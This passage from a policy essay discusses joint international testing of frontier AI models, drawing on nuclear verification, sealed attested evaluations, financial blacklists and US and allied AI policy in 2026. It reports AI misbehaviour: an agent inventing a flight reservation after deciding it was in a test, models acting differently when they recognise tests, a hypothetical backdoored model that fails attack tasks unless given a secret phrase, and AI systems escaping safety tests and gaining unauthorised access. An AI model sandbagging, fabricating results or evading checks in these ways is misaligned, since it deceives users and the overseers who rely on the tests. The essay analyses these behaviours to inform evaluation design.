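Scoring also has to allow for agents that fail before they reach the dangerous part of a task. In the exercise by Singapore and South Korea, an agent was supposed to summarise software issues and remove any sensitive data. It read only the titles, so it never saw the sensitive data. The AI grader credited this as a protective measure, but the human grader marked the safety question as not applicable. Baek and colleagues left such cases out of the safety score but reported how many there were. If these cases had counted as safe, an incompetent agent could have earned a high safety score.

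### Models that recognise a test

A model that notices signs of a test, such as fake names or a half-working website, may act more cautiously than it would with real customers, or make less effort. Baek and colleagues saw a milder version of this when an agent could not open a flight-booking site. It decided it was in a "demo/test environment", invented a reservation and put the flights in the user's calendar. Explicit remarks like this were rare and appeared in only one of the 12 scenarios.

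NAAIMES warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so, and that researchers still cannot reliably measure this. Testers can make their environments more realistic and report any signs of recognition alongside the score. Joint testing helps somewhat, because two institutes with different environments are less likely to give the model the same clues, but the model could still recognise both tests. Close agreement between two laboratories shows that the test is repeatable, but the model may still behave differently in use.

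### How rivals measured each other's nuclear explosions

All these methods assume that the laboratories trust each other enough to exchange transcripts. The United States and the Soviet Union had less trust than that when they had to agree on measurements in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but by 1988 neither had ratified it. American officials suspected that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. The Soviet government wanted to measure explosions from a distance by the seismic waves they produced. But these waves travel differently through different rock, so the same reading can mean a larger explosion at one site than at another. The Americans preferred to lower a cable into the ground near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from one end, and instruments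 measure how quickly it shortens. A faster shock wave means a bigger explosion.

The governments agreed to try the methods together. On 17 August 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September, American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in what is now Kazakhstan. Each side could compare its readings with the host's. In 1990 they agreed on detailed rules for checking the treaty, which took effect that December. The rules let the host attach a device to block any signals in the cable that were unrelated to the size of the explosion, since they might have revealed something about the bomb's design.

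The experiment was narrow enough to succeed. It covered one question and one explosion in each country, and neither side had to show the other a warhead. Two rival states could start just as small with AI by each testing the same open-weight model on the same tasks, which would show whether their methods gave the same results before either side risked revealing a secret. The analogy is weaker in one respect, because an explosion has a definite size while a model's score depends on how hard the testers try to draw out its abilities.

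### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Arms-control scientists have also studied how to confirm that a container holds a real nuclear warhead, a problem closer to testing a secret model. Detectors can identify a warhead by its radiation, but a full reading would reveal too much about the design. An information barrier solves this by doing the analysis inside a sealed device. The device might check whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade and whether there is more than an agreed amount. It then shows only a green or red light.

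The owner of the warhead fears that the device secretly stores the full reading, and the inspector fears that the owner has rigged it to show green. One remedy is to build several identical devices from simple parts that both sides understand. The inspector then picks one at random to use and another to take apart. The owner keeps the used device afterwards, so nobody can extract the reading from it.

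The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on information barriers from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built one together. But no arms-control treaty has yet relied on one to confirm a warhead, so even for nuclear weapons they have been tried only in demonstrations.

### A sealed test for an AI model

Attested computation could do the same job for the cyber model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running tests inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. This is meant to let an auditor test a model without exposing the model or sensitive data.

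Suppose a Chinese institute has secret attack tasks and the American company has secret weights. A sealed test could work like this:

1. The company calculates a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short string of characters that would change completely if anyone altered a single number in the file. Nobody can work out the weights from it. The company gives the fingerprint to the Chinese institute.
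2. The institute does the same for its tasks, so that it cannot change them after seeing the result.
3. Both sides read the program that will load the model, run the tasks and score the answers. The program itself is not secret. They agree on its fingerprint too.
4. The program starts in the protected part of the computer. The chip calculates the fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Both sides check the signature and confirm that this is the program they approved.
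5. Only then does each side send the key to its encrypted files. The program decrypts the weights and the tasks, and stops if their fingerprints differ from those exchanged earlier.
6. The program runs the tasks and releases only the agreed result, such as "14 of 50 solved", together with the fingerprints of the model, the tasks and the program. The chip signs this record.
7. Both sides check the signature. Either can show the record to other governments, which can check it without seeing the weights or the tasks.

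If the hardware worked as intended, the signed record would prove that a particular program had given a particular score to a particular file, but not that the tasks were well chosen. The Chinese institute might pick unreasonably hard ones, for instance, so both sides would first want to try comparable tasks on a public model.

### What remains unproven

*Attestable Audits* acknowledges that the method depends on trusting the hardware provider. Most of the suitable chips come from American companies, so China would have to believe that no American agency had obtained the signing keys. The United States would have the same worry about Chinese chips. The two sides could run the test on one machine from each country, but the results would not match exactly, so they would have to agree in advance how large a difference to accept. NAAIMES notes that a model's output can vary even when testers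 set its randomness to zero.

Someone with physical access to the machine may also be able to defeat the protection. In the BadRAM attack, researchers used very cheap equipment to tamper with a computer's memory modules and get past one major chip maker's protections. The company should therefore not be alone with the machine, and the secure-room safeguards from the previous section would still be necessary.

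A more basic problem is that a sealed test releasing only a score would hide cheating, software faults and misunderstood instructions. Testers discover these by reading transcripts, as NAAIMES advises. If METR had tested GPT-5.6 Sol this way, it would have received a number between 11 and 270 hours, with no way to tell how much of it came from cheating. The sealed program could include an AI grader that looks for cheating, and asking it narrow factual questions would make its verdicts more reliable. A neutral specialist could also read the transcripts in a secure room and report only agreed categories of problem. That would work better, but both sides would have to trust the specialist.

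Complex tests are harder to seal as well. A set of questions fits on one protected machine, but a realistic attack needs a simulated network of about 20 computers, each of which could leak part of the test if it weren't protected. Sealing a test would also weaken elicitation, because testers improve their prompts by watching where the model goes wrong.

A fingerprint also doesn't show that the tested model is the one in use. The company could submit one file and sell access to another, or to a compressed version of the tested file that behaves differently. *Attestable Audits* envisages users as well as auditors checking a model, which would require the computers that serve customers to produce their own signed fingerprints. Testers could then compare these with the fingerprint on the certificate at random times. But the check covers only the computers that take part, so the company could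 run a more capable model on other machines, just as Iraq ran its secret programme outside the declared part of its nuclear sites.

A dishonest developer could even train the tested model to fail attack tasks unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. The fingerprint would match and the low score would be genuine, yet anyone who knew the phrase could still use the skill. Retraining a copy during the test might reveal the hidden skill, but the sealed program would need permission and enough computing power to do this.

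For now, a sealed test works best for simple questions about a declared model, such as how many tasks from a fixed set it can solve. To find out whether a model had been hidden from them, rivals would need other evidence, including records of computing use and interviews with staff.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. It is unclear whether testing has come up in the talks since then.

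The incident channel could still give both governments a reason to adopt one part of the sealed test, the recording of model fingerprints. If an AI agent attacked a Chinese bank, Beijing might ask Washington whether an American model was responsible. Washington could give a more useful answer if developers already recorded the fingerprints of the models they ran, because investigators could then establish which version was active at the time. Developers could do this without giving either government access to the weights.

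A joint trial on an open-weight model would be a natural next step. Chinese companies have published several suitable models, so neither side would have to reveal a secret one. Each country could run the same harmless tasks, such as repairing faulty software, and exchange full transcripts. If their results differed by almost ten points, as the British and American reading scores did in the pilot, the two countries could find the cause before measuring anything dangerous.

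## Deciding what follows from a test, and keeping members in

Once the testers agree on a result, somebody has to act on it. Suppose they report on day 29 of the 30, the day before sales start, that the American company's cyber model took over an imitation corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts and that simple rewording got past its protections. The table lists the possible responses, from mildest to harshest.

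| Response | Who must agree | How somebody could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential report to the developer | Nobody else | The company ignores it |
| Warning to governments | The company, by contract; Washington, if export rules cover the details | The company disputes which details are secret until the model is on sale |
| Publication | The institution, after a short period for redactions | The company releases first and attacks the method |
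| Meeting of states | The members, unless the charter calls it automatically | A powerful state stays away or blocks a joint statement |
| Refusal of market access | Each government, under its own law | The company sells elsewhere, and foreign customers connect through an intermediary |
| Loss of advanced chips | The few countries that control the supply, above all the United States | The company uses chips it already has, rents them abroad or buys smuggled ones |

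### What can still happen on day 29

Sending the confidential report takes an hour, but repairing the protections and having them retested would take the company more than a day, so heeding the report would mean missing the launch date. The company might still delay for fear of being sued. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes Jay Clayton, who heads President Trump's AI task force, as saying of products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." A company that launched after a written warning would find it hard to claim later that it hadn't known about the problem.

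A warning to governments is useful even if the launch goes ahead, because banks can still disconnect or repair their weakest systems. The warning should describe what the model can do but leave out the prompts that worked. Leaving them out would also make the warning easier to clear under American export rules.

Publishing the finding warns customers and investors, but doing so on day 29 would also alert attackers that the protections are weak. The institution could publish its overall finding immediately and withhold the details for the period set in the access agreement.

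The Norwegian-Finnish call would have states meet when a model crosses a capability threshold. Ministers could perhaps meet by video within three days, but they might not agree on anything. In September and October 2026, France tried to set up a G7 group to test advanced models and share information about incidents. *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the United States would not join the other six members in a joint statement. A charter could reduce the problem of disagreement by convening the meeting automatically and letting willing states suspend sales without the others.

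The European Commission could restrict sales from day 30, but many other governments would first need a new law. Withholding chips would be slower still, and would not affect a model the company has already trained. Belfield would let a company build a large stock of chips only if it accepted oversight, so the threat applies to its next model. Chip controls can also be evaded. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, mention allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, helped to provide restricted chips to China.

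Without an American law, the response most likely to delay the launch is one the company has already agreed to. The access agreement could include a standstill, which would postpone the release for 14 days after a bad result while a second team repeats the failed tests. If the second team did not confirm the result, the standstill would end automatically. The company could still break its promise, but it would lose the certificate and might have to pay damages.

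### Lists of countries and inspections of ships

Two existing systems put pressure on states that never agreed to be bound. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. It has no treaty and cannot fine anyone. Three times a year it updates a "grey" list of countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses and a "black" list of countries whose transactions need extra precautions.

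Most of the pressure comes from banks, which check payments to and from a listed country more closely, charge more for them or refuse them. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund studied 89 emerging and developing countries and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. That is a very large effect, and it is hard to separate from the effects of other problems that listed countries often have. Pakistan, which was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022, completed 34 required actions to get off it.

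It is much less clear that the lists have reduced money laundering, which nobody can measure well. They also harm honest people in poor countries when banks decide that dealing with a whole country is too much trouble. According to TechCentral, Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, thinks bodies like FATF worked because non-compliance carried real penalties. He said that when compliance is voluntary, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard".

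The second system deals with ships. A ship sails under the law of the country that registers it, and some countries register ships without checking them properly. In 1982, 14 European maritime authorities agreed in Paris to inspect foreign ships in their ports and share the results. Inspectors can detain a dangerous ship until its owner repairs it, and the whole group can ban repeat offenders. In recent years, roughly one inspection in 25 has led to a detention. The main safety treaties also require port authorities to treat ships from non-member countries no more favourably than ships from member countries, so a country's ships gain little if it stays out of the treaties.

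Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff examined Swedish inspections of ships from 1996 to 2001 and estimated that an inspection reduced the number of faults found at the next one by 63 per cent. Ships can still avoid strict ports, as many tankers carrying sanctioned oil do.

### What would serve as a port for AI

An AI port would be a place that a foreign model has to pass through to reach customers, and where the local government has authority. Two candidates are cloud companies that host models and app stores that sell access to them. Regulated customers may be better candidates. Bank supervisors already inspect how banks use technology, and could forbid banks to use an untested model. Regulators of hospitals and power companies could do the same.

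Members could then copy the shipping rule and require the same test of every model, wherever its developer is based. The American company would need a certificate to sell the cyber model to a German bank even if the United States never joined. According to allAfrica, President Macron suggested something similar in November, arguing that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call.

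However, these checks protect a model's buyers better than the people it is used to attack. A criminal in a third country could use the cyber model against a bank in Barbados without the model passing through any Barbadian company. The checks would help that bank only if the developer changed the model everywhere to avoid losing sales. The European market may be large enough to make a developer do this, but the Barbadian market is not. The checks would do even less against open-weight models.

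If a state refused untested models, its banks would lose access to tools that find flaws in their systems, possibly for months. The US government might also retaliate with tariffs.

### Why states and companies would join

Demis Hassabis expects companies to want the "frontier" label that comes with testing, which he called a "prestige kind of asset" in an interview that TechCentral quotes. Prestige alone seems a weak reason to risk a delay, and the label would reward a model's power rather than its safety. A certificate would be a stronger incentive if banks had to ask for it or insurers charged less to customers who used certified models.

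A joint test would spare companies duplicate work only if members gave up their own tests. Otherwise it would simply be one more.

The companies may value predictability more after the shutdown of June 2026. TechCentral explains that under Hassabis's plan, testers would have examined Fable 5 against a published protocol before its release, and the company would have fixed later flaws through an agreed process. The US government would keep its export-control powers, so a certificate would make a sudden shutdown less likely but wouldn't rule it out.

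An offer of chips would attract states that import them, but the institution could make that offer only if the United States agreed. Influence is easier to offer. TechCentral notes that Hassabis's board would include industry, the US government and open-source developers, but no African government. Giving African governments votes would make an institution more attractive to them, though probably less attractive to Washington. China might accept an arrangement like this, since *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that it is not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework.

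### What countries without developers would get

A country like Barbados would benefit most immediately from a right to the warnings, including the confidential ones. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, also wants the power to cut off a model in an emergency to be "a condition of the sale", allAfrica reports. A small country negotiating alone might not get that term, but an institution could put it in a standard contract for all its members.

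UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges. The declaration from the Bridgetown summit names no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung. If the fund raised the full amount and divided it equally among the 158 UN members outside the network of national institutes, each would receive about $19 million. That would pay for about three months of the British institute's work, or almost two years of CAISI's. Since the fund is for AI capacity in general, testing would get only part of it. Regional laboratories would therefore make more sense than 158 national ones. The UN's existing network of 27 centres of expertise in five regions could host some of them.

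Tests in local languages need much less money. Suppose a national team puts 1,000 prompts to the cyber model in its own language. If each exchange uses 2,000 tokens, at $20 per million tokens, the computing costs $40. If two native speakers each spend five minutes on every answer, each needs about 83 hours, or roughly two working weeks. The team could do this within the 30 days using ordinary queries. Its results would belong in the joint report because an attacker who gets past the protections by writing in Telugu or a Caribbean creole can use the answer anywhere.

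### Who should pay

Five developers could fund an institution with the British institute's budget for $16 million each a year, which they could easily afford.

Testers may try to please whoever pays them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had other people repeat a sample of the measurements. These auditors were far less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories then polluted less.

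Industry fees can also create pressure for speed. American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992, and in return the agency reviews drugs under deadlines. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. Agency officials disputed the data.

State funding is also risky, because a government can threaten to withhold its share if a test embarrasses one of its companies, or it can leave, as the United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026 after being its largest contributor. A compulsory levy on developers, collected by governments and paid into a common pool, would probably work better than either source alone. The institution would assign the testers, and the fee would be the same whatever they found. The institution should also keep a reserve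 large enough to operate for a year or two without its biggest contributor.

### Capture, false assurance and long queues

Capture means an institution starts to serve the companies it is supposed to judge. Hassabis proposes a board with a majority of independent members, which would help. But Wheeler warns that a process limited to companies solves the companies' problems while giving governments "cover to appear to be doing something". One early sign of capture would be private talks about the rules with only the largest developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that discussed the regulation of frontier models at the White House in August 2026. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes smaller companies as unhappy about the secrecy. Other signs would be testers who regularly leave for jobs at the companies they tested,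 and years of tests without a single bad result. A government can also capture the institution, for instance if bad results go mostly to foreign models.

People may also take approval as proof that a model is safe. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and testers catch nine out of ten dangerous models without ever rejecting a safe one. Out of 100 models, they would approve 90 safe ones and one dangerous one. After 40 approvals, the chance that at least one approved model is dangerous would be:

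1 − (90/91)⁴⁰ ≈ 36 per cent

Even these good testers would therefore probably approve a dangerous model sooner or later. The public should start to worry when companies advertise their certificates, or when banks stop doing their own checks on certified models. Each certificate should list the questions the testers did not examine, and should expire after a few months.

A queue could make the tests useless even if they were accurate. Suppose one team tests models one after another, 30 days each, and developers submit them at random times. If *u* is the share of the year in which the team is busy, then:

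average wait = 30 days × *u* ÷ (2 × (1 − *u*))

A team that is busy half the time tests about six models a year, and each model waits 15 days on average. With nine models a year the average wait is 45 days, and with eleven it is 135, which is longer than the four months in which a rival may catch up. The institution therefore needs spare capacity, even if it looks wasteful in quiet months. Signs that waits are too long include certificates for models that the developer has already replaced, and companies reserving places for models they have not yet trained.

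The charter must also specify what happens if testers miss their deadline. If the company may then release the model, it gains by answering the testers slowly. If the release stays blocked, the testers have little reason to hurry. One solution is to allow release only if the company caused none of the delay, and to label the model publicly as untested.

### The American position

The Trump administration prefers company commitments over binding rules. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive among those who attended the meeting but did not sign. Each signatory promised four layers of control: technical monitoring of its models, an internal team to check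 the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board. The accord is not legally enforceable, though its text leaves open the possibility that governments will later make its measures law.

On 3 December the companies agreed to dates for some of this. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they will hire external auditors by 31 December and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These steps could improve safety sooner than a treaty would. But each company hires its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did, and the accord sets no single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls work, so a good report on the company with the cyber model would not show a foreign government how dangerous the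 model itself is.

The administration rejects international control for several reasons. President Trump argues that it could hold the United States back in its race with China. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *US opposes globalist regulation of AI*, 2026). Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said in June that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction (Prokerala, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). A White House official called the French plan for the G7 vague and worried about unnecessary bureaucracy. For similar reasons, the United States asked the G20 not to create any new bodies for governing AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, 2026).

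The worry about bureaucracy is reasonable if a committee of states would have to approve every release, but much weaker if the group would only compare test results and share incident reports, which is roughly what France proposed.

Since October the administration has demanded more from companies. Anthropic disclosed that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. On 9 October, Clayton's task force said that all AI companies must report incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". It named no penalty for companies that failed to do so, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. About a week later, MeriTalk reported that the task force was still considering mandatory reporting, so it is unclear whether the demand is legally binding.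 The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force's recommendations are due in February 2027.

### How states that want binding tests reply

Supporters of binding tests say the incidents of 2026 have already shown what voluntary controls can miss. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders who signed the Norwegian-Finnish call cited AI systems that had escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Mottley argues that only governments willing to legislate can limit the companies' power. The accord is also a promise to the US government, so a government in Europe or the Caribbean cannot hold the companies to it.

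These states are also looking for ways to proceed without American consent. Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, plans to return to the G7 talks in December and to promote testing within Europe in the meantime. Britain did not sign the Norwegian-Finnish call, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement when Britain takes over the G20 presidency. American and Chinese officials have held technical talks on AI safeguards, though Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in November that there was nothing to announce (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*).

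The American position could change too. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, and in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had heavily influenced their choice. Lau and colleagues find it unclear what Congress will do in response. A federal law requiring tests before release would need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto, and the Democrats do not have two-thirds of either house by themselves.
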